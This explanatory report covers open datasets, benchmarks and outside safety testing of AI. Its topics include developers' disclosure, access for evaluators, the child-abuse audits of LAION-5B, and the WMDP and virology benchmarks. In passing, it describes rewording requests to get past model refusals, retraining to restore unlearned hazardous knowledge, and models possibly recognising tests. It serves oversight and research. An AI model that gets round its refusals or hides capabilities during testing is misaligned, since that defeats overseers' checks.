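# Open datasets, shared benchmarks and safety-evaluation platforms in the public oversight of AI

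## What open evaluation resources are and what outsiders need to use them

Open evaluation resources are the datasets, tests, software and records of results that people outside an AI company can use to check what its systems do. Researchers, governments, journalists and civil society groups all use them. When many of these groups check AI systems and can build on each other's work, they provide collective oversight. The usual alternative is to rely on what the developer reports. A company that releases a model tends to publish a "model card" or "system card" with it, which describes the model and gives the company's own test results.

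Much of the testing concerns safety. A safety evaluation checks whether a model can do harm, will help someone do harm, or behaves in ways its users did not intend.

### A ten-question test

Suppose a university group wants to know whether chatbots will help with crime. It writes ten harmful requests, including one for a letter that would trick a pensioner into giving up her bank details and one for a way past a neighbour's burglar alarm. That list is a dataset, and it is an open dataset if anyone may download and inspect it under stated terms. The group adds a scoring rule: a model earns one point for each request on which it gives no usable help. The requests and the rule together make a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. To run it, the group writes a program that sends the requests to each model, stores the answers, applies the rule and records the scores. Such a program is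 an evaluation platform, though some platforms are services that run tests for other people. If Model A scores 9 and Model B scores 7, a public ranking of those scores is a leaderboard.

Model A may be safer, but ten questions are very few. The models failed four times in total, and if those failures had been split between them at random, an uneven split would have been more likely than an even one. Suppose also that someone reads the answers and finds that two of Model B's three failures were general explanations of how a fraud works, which the rule counted as usable help. Under a slightly milder rule, both models would score 9, but nobody could learn this from the leaderboard.

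"Open" is therefore a loose word for a benchmark. The group could publish any of five things and keep back the rest.

| What the group could open | What an outsider could then do |
|---|---|
| The questions | Judge whether they cover the harms that matter, and put them to other models |
| The scoring code | See what counted as a failure, and apply the same rule elsewhere |
| The raw answers | Score them again and look for mistakes |
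| The results | Compare the models, so far as the outsider trusts the tester |
| The model | Repeat the test, and try different ones |

The group usually doesn't control the model, because a company owns it. Some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Others sell access to a model that stays on their own computers, and they can change or withdraw it, after which nobody can repeat the test exactly. Even a company that releases a model's weights can keep the training data secret.

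Publishing a benchmark's questions can make its scores less reliable. Developers train models on text from the web, which can include published benchmarks, and a model may also find the answers online during the test. This problem, called contamination, badly weakened the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A contaminated model may do well on the test questions because it has seen them before, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. Benchmark makers often respond by withholding some questions from the public, known as hidden test items, so that nobody can train on them. Outsiders then have to trust the makers about the quality of questions they can't see.

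A person can read a few hundred answers but not a hundred thousand, so testers often use an automated judge, an AI model that scores another model's answers. The judge makes mistakes too, which is a strong reason to publish the raw answers along with the scores.

### Why developers' own reports are not enough

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders publish on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. They gathered 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them produced entirely by third parties. Annotators scored the reporting on each topic from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no reported evaluation, 1 a vague mention,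 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64, and third parties scored higher on all seven topics.

Some of that gap probably comes from the sampling. A developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out, whereas the team found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of those topics and kept only peer-reviewed ones. Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail a report gives and did not assess whether the evaluations were sound.

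Some developers' reporting has worsened over time. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023. Because they had reported these costs before, difficulty alone can't explain the decline. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that "the environment has become a touchy subject". Another said that evaluations often run only when they help to sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

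Outsiders can make up for only part of this. They can test a model for bias on their own, but they cannot work out how much electricity its training used or what its data labellers earned unless the developer discloses the underlying figures. About 8% of the developers' reports covered data and moderation labour, and third parties published almost nothing on it. Third parties also tend to study famous models. In the sample, they studied American models most, followed by Chinese ones, and gave lesser-known models little attention.

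The study left out tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons. More generally, developers' own tests make up most of the published evaluations of the most advanced models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to whoever ran it and whoever paid for it. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators worked with several developers, and some took funding from developers they helped to evaluate. These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose.

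The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, says in *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and supply expertise that a company lacks. It recommends such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves that decision to the companies.

### What an outside evaluator needs

To test a commercial model properly, the university group first needs access to it. Anyone with an account can get black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs but not see the model's internal workings. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different words. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the parameters and the computations behind an answer, and retrain the model to see what changes. An open-weight model gives white-box access to everyone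 who has the computers to run it. Documents and conversations with staff are a separate kind of access, which model access cannot replace.

Black-box testing shows how a model responded to the requests that testers tried. If Model A refuses to write the fraudulent letter, the group cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or has learned to decline, and a differently worded request might produce the letter. Retraining the model on a few examples of compliance would help to settle this. Examining its internal computations might also help, and could reveal whether the model had recognised the request as a test. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for many rigorous audits. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) conclude from that work, in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, that an evaluator may have full control over a test's design and still be unable to carry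 out the test the question requires.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Our university group has design authority but may lack infrastructure authority. Even when a company runs the model, it charges for each request, and a serious test repeats its questions many times and follows up on odd answers. Companies sometimes help by giving evaluators free credits, but Adan and colleagues count these as only partial control, since the provider can stop giving them. Evaluators in countries with little computing capacity have the most difficulty.

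Outsiders who test models also risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, because a researcher who asks for a fraudulent letter looks the same as a fraudster to a company's abuse filters. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues called for a safe harbour, a commitment by companies not to penalise people who test models in good faith and follow set rules. One worry is that fraudsters would also claim to be doing research. To address this, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies protect only evaluators who comply with established best practices. That would suit professional auditors better than a lone student who happens to find something alarming, though open oversight is supposed to include such independent researchers too.

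Finally, outside evaluators need freedom to publish. An evaluator who needs the developer's approval before releasing a result can advise the developer but can't reliably inform anybody else. Even without a veto, an evaluator who hopes for access to next year's model has a reason to judge this year's leniently. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation by the evaluator's freedom to choose methods, interpret results and report them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. They also require that the evaluator be able to run and repeat the tests and have the means to keep going over time.

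The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, turned several of these needs into a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Its minimum conditions, as Adan and colleagues summarise them, are as follows:

- **Access:** the evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internals.
- **Resources:** there is enough computing power for exploratory and repeated testing, and enough time for a thorough assessment.
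- **Autonomy:** the evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.
- **Transparency:** the evaluator explains the methods.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says evaluators should state why they built a test, which risks it addresses and which settings its results apply to. Our group's ten requests, for example, concern ordinary crime, so a good score on them is no evidence about biological weapons.

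AEF-1 is useful for judging an evaluation that has already been arranged. It is less useful to an evaluator who cannot get access, which is the problem Adan and colleagues built their framework around.

### How far practice fell short in early 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the gap between these needs and normal practice. They found that most outside assessments relied on public information and on products anyone could use. These sources rarely showed the exact conditions of a company's tests, or whether the company had softened or withheld bad results. Developers who granted deeper access usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom saw, and they could influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what was made public. Outsiders examine consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains more rigorously than they examine AI.

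As a remedy, the paper proposes audits in which independent experts would receive confidential information under secure conditions, check the company's safety and security claims against it, and publish their conclusions. It also proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to express how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest level matches best practice in early 2026 and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second requires more non-public information and covers the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but according to the paper, neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

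They also argue that publishing more will never be enough, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. This seems right for details such as how a company protects its models from theft. It is less convincing for the matters that Reuel's team studied, such as energy use and labelling arrangements, which a company could publish without helping anyone do harm. Brundage has an interest in the outcome, since he runs AVERI, an institute that promotes and carries out such audits.

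### What companies now offer

Companies' basic offer to outside evaluators is early access to a model through an API, a connection that lets the evaluator's software send requests to the model. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Anthropic uses settings that prevent it from storing the content of external tests, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

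A June 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 shows roughly what outsiders can learn from API access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. The tasks were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so METR also used past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Deeper access would not have provided more or harder tasks, but METR's reliance on Anthropic's information shows how quickly an outside test can come to depend on the developer.

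Testing through an API also puts the questions on the developer's machines, which is a problem when the questions are supposed to stay hidden. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot that tried to solve this. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The model's parameters and AVERI's questions were encrypted before they entered the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and Google's own services verified the enclave. The public learned a good deal about the method but nothing about Gemini, because AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no score for the model.

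In the autumn of 2026 companies began to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, put the team at six people and reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. According to METR's first report from this period, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that they had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it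 did so. Readers get a useful, honest account of what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning as they could by rescoring a set of published answers.

OpenAI followed in November with pilots involving four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be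 enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it missed the pledge, but welcomed the credible partners and useful investigations that nobody had forced OpenAI to accept.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled who should pay for evaluation, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That money could fund many tests, but it would also tie a large evaluator's business to a company it evaluates.

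Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that outside safety testing still depends mostly on companies' willingness to cooperate. Some legal and quasi-legal duties are appearing. According to MINT Research, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers of advanced AI with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them from January 2028.

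## LAION-5B, a training dataset outsiders could inspect

All of these arrangements give outsiders access to a finished model. Few companies let outsiders see their training data, which shapes what a model can produce. LAION-5B was a rare exception. It was a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption, which a non-profit called LAION released in 2022 for training image models. Anyone could download the list and search it for harmful material, and in 2023 outsiders found links to images of child sexual abuse.

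### How LAION built and filtered it

Image models learn from pictures paired with text. OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, on 400 million such pairs, and other companies later used billions. None of them published the data. LAION wanted to give other researchers a dataset of similar size that they could also audit, as Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues explained in *LAION-5B* (2022).

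The team started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted images that had alt-text, the description that website authors attach for blind readers. Their software downloaded the images, dropped tiny files and captions of fewer than five characters, and used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image. They discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Of the remaining pairs, 2.32 billion had English captions.

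LAION published the links, captions and scores but not the images. To train a model on the dataset, users had to run a program that downloaded each image from its original site.

The CLIP score measures only whether a caption fits its image, so an accurately described picture of abuse could pass. The team used a further filter to remove illegal images. They kept pornographic and offensive ones, with a tag, so that researchers could study them and users could decide what to exclude. The tag marked about 3% of images as unsafe. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only, but *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen all trained commercial image generators on parts of it.

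### The audits for hateful and abusive content

Outside audits began with LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor from 2021. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) found that typing everyday words such as "Asian", "Latina" and "aunty" into LAION's own search tool brought up pornography, and some results showed rape. They also searched the captions directly, to check that the search tool wasn't to blame. Of 34,516 captions containing "desi", a word for South Asian people and things, 34% had a sexual term in the caption or the link. LAION's filter had labelled most of those image-caption pairs as probably safe. The 34% may be too high, because the list of sexual terms included "hot", which a simple text search would also find inside "photo". The pictures returned by the search tool are better evidence that the filter was weak.

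Two years later, in *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a larger dataset also had a higher proportion of hateful content. They ran 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B through software that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive language. It flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-5B captions. At the second rate, it would flag about eight million captions across the English part of LAION-5B.

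The difference is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but dataset size may not have caused it. LAION had also loosened its CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 and may have drawn on poorer parts of the web archive. The hate detector's scores are also debatable. It gave 0.90 to a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. LAION's safety tag missed violent sexual captions attached to harmless pictures because it depended only on the image.

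The team lacked the resources to examine the images as well. Downloading the English part of LAION-5B alone took 6.2 terabytes of storage, and the analysis needed additional computing power. They complained that assembling such a dataset costs less than auditing it, and that the work of auditing usually falls to researchers with few resources.

### The search for child sexual abuse material

Checking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) was harder still, because searching for it is illegal. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online harms, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that people had traded anecdotes about bad images in the dataset but nobody had measured the problem. LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility that the dataset contained CSAM in public chats as early as 2021, according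 to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

Thiel's project began in September 2023, after an outsider reported suspect images to the Observatory and said that nobody would act on them. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods that did not require the researchers to look at the images:

- They sent links that LAION's own filter had rated as most likely unsafe to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
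- The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches.
- Starting from confirmed matches, the researchers searched the dataset for images with similar content and sent those to PhotoDNA too.
- A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, picked out possible abuse images that were not yet in any database, and the Canadian centre reviewed the likeliest.
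- They compared fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

The Observatory examined more than 32 million entries and found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Since the researchers had picked the most suspicious entries, nobody can scale these numbers up to the whole dataset. They are probably an undercount, though, because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, and developers who had downloaded the images earlier may have collected material that had since vanished. Thiel guessed that the true total was two to five times what he had found.

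LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. When withdrawing them, LAION (2023) pointed out that it had published filters for illegal content before releasing any data. LAION (2024) later complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg only one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because LAION would probably have taken the links offline sooner if it had been told earlier.

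If LAION had deleted only the links to abuse images, anyone could have compared the old and new versions of the dataset to find them. LAION therefore removed them along with a far larger number of harmless entries. To identify the links, it compared the dataset's stored fingerprints with about 16 million from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with a list from Thiel. It found 2,236 matches, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION also removed links to private information about children that Human Rights Watch had reported. It released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs. Users must state their affiliation and agree to use it for research, so it is a little less open than the original.

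The figure of 2,236 is an upper bound only on matches to those lists, though LAION called it a strict upper bound and said it refuted claims of many thousands of links. LAION's check could not find abuse images that no organisation had recorded, and because it compared exact fingerprints, it could also miss cropped or resized copies. LAION's count therefore does not rule out Thiel's higher guess, which remains unproven.

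### Whether openness helped or did harm

Openness arguably exposed a harm in LAION-5B that closed datasets may share. Thiel told Hendrix that he could do the analysis only because the makers had been transparent about their training data. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees.

Later evidence supports him. A Bloomberg investigation, carried in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), found that Amazon had made hundreds of thousands of reports to NCMEC in 2025 after scanning its training data. Google and OpenAI had also found suspected abuse material in theirs, while Anthropic said it had reported none. The true quantity is hard to estimate from Amazon's numbers because the company set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little and acknowledged a high rate of false positives.

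Outsiders could not work this out themselves. Amazon did not say where the images came from, and NCMEC said it could do nothing with the reports. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* pointed out that none of the 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated images. Amazon had filed them under a heading for generative AI, and for six months journalists and politicians took them as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Thiel's team, by contrast, had the links and could pass them to child-protection organisations for removal.

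Still, Amazon says it removed the flagged material before training, whereas Thiel found such material in LAION-5B after developers had trained popular models on the dataset. A company can audit closed data well if it chooses to, and a regulator could do so in confidence. Only open data allows an audit by someone whom neither the company nor the regulator picked, though it doesn't guarantee that anybody will do one. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors, had been available to download since 2019, and more than 250 academic works had used or cited it. The Canadian centre didn't find the over 120 images of known abuse victims in it until 2025, as 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reported.

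The opposing view is that openness spread the material and that the withdrawal came too late to undo this. Thiel partly agreed. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes him as saying that the dataset should have stayed within a research operation, if anywhere, and needed much more scrutiny before its open release. The images were already on public websites, but anyone who followed LAION's instructions in full would have unknowingly copied some of them. Because no one hosted the pictures centrally, LAION could only ask people to delete or clean their copies. Eight months after the withdrawal, it was still urging laboratories with the old version to switch.

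Trained models are even harder to recall. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of models from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and he knew of several cases of people apparently using such models to make sexual images of schoolchildren. Fortune (2023) reported that the Observatory had asked platforms to stop offering older versions. In 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. It is unclear how much the abuse images contributed to these models' abilities. Thiel noted in his report that a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex, so removing a few thousand links would not have made the models safe.

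The abuse material in LAION-5B makes a stronger case for checking datasets before publication than for keeping them secret. Some information is too dangerous to publish at all, but the illegal material was a tiny share of this dataset, and Thiel thought a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION filter out every known image while assembling it.

Private information is a better argument against releasing such data, because no organisation keeps a list of fingerprints for everyone's personal documents. In CommonPool, another team's 12.8-billion-pair successor to LAION-5B, Hong and colleagues found passport and credit card numbers, and estimated that there were at least 136,000 images of CVs. CommonPool's makers had supplied a tool to blur faces, but the researchers estimated that it missed at least 100 million. People had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets more than 2.2 million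 times. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identified 833 pregnancy ultrasounds in LAION-400M, some with names, places, dates or phone numbers. Parents often post these pictures for family and friends, and few would think to search a training dataset for them. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B, a LAION author replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

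### What developers disclose in 2026

Leading developers still reveal little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard for major AI companies, lists training data among the subjects they are least open about.

The EU now requires some disclosure. Its AI Act obliges anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including an open-weight model, to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must cover:

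| Type of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The names of large ones |
| Data scraped from the web | A description, the crawlers and dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (less for small companies) |
| Licensed and other private data | Limited or general information |
| Users' data | Minimal information about what the developer collected through its products |
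| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |

Developers must also describe how they removed illegal content. They do not have to list individual works or the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of data only in very broad ranges. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Such a summary would help an auditor if a developer had used a public dataset like LAION-5B, since the auditor could examine the dataset. It would help much less if the developer had scraped its own data. Outsiders who knew only that a company took pictures from a certain photo-sharing site would not know which pictures it took, so they could not repeat Thiel's search.

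Early compliance was poor. An exhaustive search in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The duty to publish them had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

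LAION has continued to release very large open datasets, including one with 13 million hours of video, which it announced in its *News & releases*. Other groups have built smaller datasets around documented licences. Public Domain 12M, which the company Spawning released in 2024, pairs captions with about 12 million images that are in the public domain or under an equivalent waiver, and is roughly one five-hundredth the size of LAION-5B. The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its academic partners released in 2025, has eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Clear licences deal with copyright if whoever posted a work had the right to license it, but they do not establish that the people in a photograph agreed to its use.

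## WMDP, a public test of dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that tests what language models know about subjects closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its makers wanted to measure dangerous knowledge, so they had a harder problem than LAION, which never wanted abuse images in its dataset and didn't need them to make it useful. They decided that they could publish the test if its questions covered material closely related to the dangerous knowledge but not the dangerous knowledge itself.

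Li, Pan and colleagues explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) that governments and leading AI companies had begun to test models for dangerous knowledge but kept most of the details private. Researchers elsewhere who wanted to make models safer had nothing to measure their progress against. The paper has more than fifty authors, who came from universities, the non-profits Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and other organisations. They produced 1,987 questions on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, each with four options. The work cost over $200,000, or roughly $55 a question.

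### How the questions stand in for dangerous ones

The specialists who wrote the questions began with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attacker might proceed. They then asked about knowledge that leads up to a dangerous step, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. In cybersecurity, for instance, a question might be about one component of an attack tool.

Before release, the team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Outside lawyers helped assess whether the set complied with US export controls, which cover technical information as well as goods.

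The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them as a private set. If WMDP is a good proxy for dangerous knowledge, a model should do about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, did so both before and after the team suppressed much of its biological knowledge. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one small model, and the private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones.

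According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon.

### A target for removing knowledge

Researchers also use WMDP to test "unlearning", which means removing knowledge from a model after training. Companies mostly train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. A model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it, however the request is worded.

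Li's team built an unlearning method called RMU, which retrains a few of a model's layers on text about hazardous topics and on ordinary Wikipedia text. On the hazardous text, the training pushes the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) towards a large multiple of a fixed random direction, so that later layers can't extract useful information from them. On the Wikipedia text, the training keeps the activations close to their original values. RMU minimises *forget loss + α × retain loss*, where each loss is the average squared distance between the activations and their target, and α sets the weight given to keeping ordinary knowledge.

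RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, where random guessing would give 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, barely changed. But its score on MMLU's virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, so RMU also removed knowledge that a medical student would need. When the team retrained a related model on text about hacking, its cybersecurity score recovered. RMU is therefore little protection for an open-weight model, since anyone can retrain it.

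### The case for publishing, premise by premise

The argument for making such a test public has four premises. Li and colleagues state some of them outright, and their case depends on the last.

1. Safety researchers need a shared measure of dangerous knowledge.
2. Outsiders can repeat a multiple-choice test cheaply and check the results.
3. Public questions allow comparison between developers.
4. The questions give attackers little help.

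Researchers clearly wanted a shared measure, since many teams have used WMDP to test unlearning methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still used it to compare a new method with RMU. Any faults in WMDP affect the results of every team that uses it.

Those faults came to light because the test is cheap to replicate. Seven months after WMDP's release, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reported that the longest option was correct in 42% of the biology questions. Options such as "all of the above" were usually right where they appeared. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three models the options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. One model had a reported training cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP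 came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Some of the correct answers may reflect knowledge rather than guesswork, because a model that knows biology can sometimes spot the only option that states a true fact. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reported that the wording of some cybersecurity questions also gives the answer away.

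Guessable questions seem to raise the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. O'Brien's team trained a model that scored 52.8% on all the biology questions but 43.2% without the 405 guessable ones. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026), a stronger model's score fell only from 85.2% to 80.1% on a reworded set meant to resist guessing.

The finding also changes how RMU's results should be read. Somebody who knows no biology can score over 40% by always picking the longest option, yet Zephyr-7B scored 31% after RMU, so it had apparently lost even the ability to guess sensibly. This suggests that RMU disrupted how the model handles such text rather than cleanly deleting facts, a possibility Li and colleagues had raised themselves. This analysis was possible only because the questions were public.

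The scores in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) are for the model before xAI added its safeguards. Outsiders can ask the public version the same questions, but they can't replicate xAI's test exactly because they don't have access to the version it used.

WMDP worked well for comparing models for a while, but scores are now close to the ceiling. The table gives percentages of correct answers. The GPT-4 scores come from Li's team, the Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b scores from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), and the human and Grok scores from xAI.

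| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Human baseline | 61 | 43 | not given |
| GPT-4 (tested 2024) | 82 | 65 | 55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86 | 77 | not given |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86 | 73 | not given |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 91 | 90 | 91 |

Meta ran the test to compare its model, CWM, with open models of similar ability, and CWM scored lowest in both biology and chemistry. This is a sensible use of a public benchmark, because a model with no more dangerous knowledge than those already available for download probably adds little danger. The test is much less useful for the strongest models, because a model stronger than Grok 4.20 could score only slightly higher.

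*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies and concluded that benchmarks were the only kind people could easily compare across companies and over time. Ho and Berg found private tests very hard to interpret. In one Anthropic test, for example, the threshold for significant added risk was five times a baseline score of 25%. Since Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores, readers couldn't tell whether a model would need to reach 125%, or whether that was possible. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy prevents misuse, but publishing the range of possible scores wouldn't help a terrorist.

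The premise about attackers has the least evidence. It rests mainly on the judgement of the experts who filtered the questions, and no published experiment measures how much the questions would help an attacker. Their judgement seems reasonable, because much of the material was already easy to find online and isolated facts fall far short of a working plan.

The text that goes with the benchmark may be more dangerous than the questions. To make unlearning possible, Li's team collected the scientific papers behind the biology questions, and people must register to download them. O'Brien and colleagues used the same papers to try to put dangerous knowledge back into models that lacked it. Since the papers can be used to restore knowledge as well as remove it, it makes sense to guard them more closely than the questions.

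### The Virology Capabilities Test and the price of restriction

In 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and restricted access to its questions. WMDP mostly tests factual knowledge, while a VCT question describes a problem with an experiment, often with a photograph, and the test-taker must work out the cause or the next step. Virologists normally learn to solve such problems from colleagues and from their own failures.

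SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team made its virology test. Sixty-eight experts contributed over 500 questions, other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them, and the team dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with images. SecureBio excluded a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous even for a restricted test.

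To compare models with people, SecureBio gave virologists questions only in the areas they had named as their specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. It also beat 94% of the virologists on the questions that each had answered, which is the fairer comparison because it uses the same questions for both.

One possible reason for the specialists' strikingly low average of 22% is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, so an expert with a different but workable approach would lose the point. SecureBio thinks models are good at finding the expert consensus because they were trained on so much expert writing. It also found several questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the key. xAI, whose Grok 4.20 scored 54%, says human baselines like these probably underestimate people with long experience of the particular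 problem.

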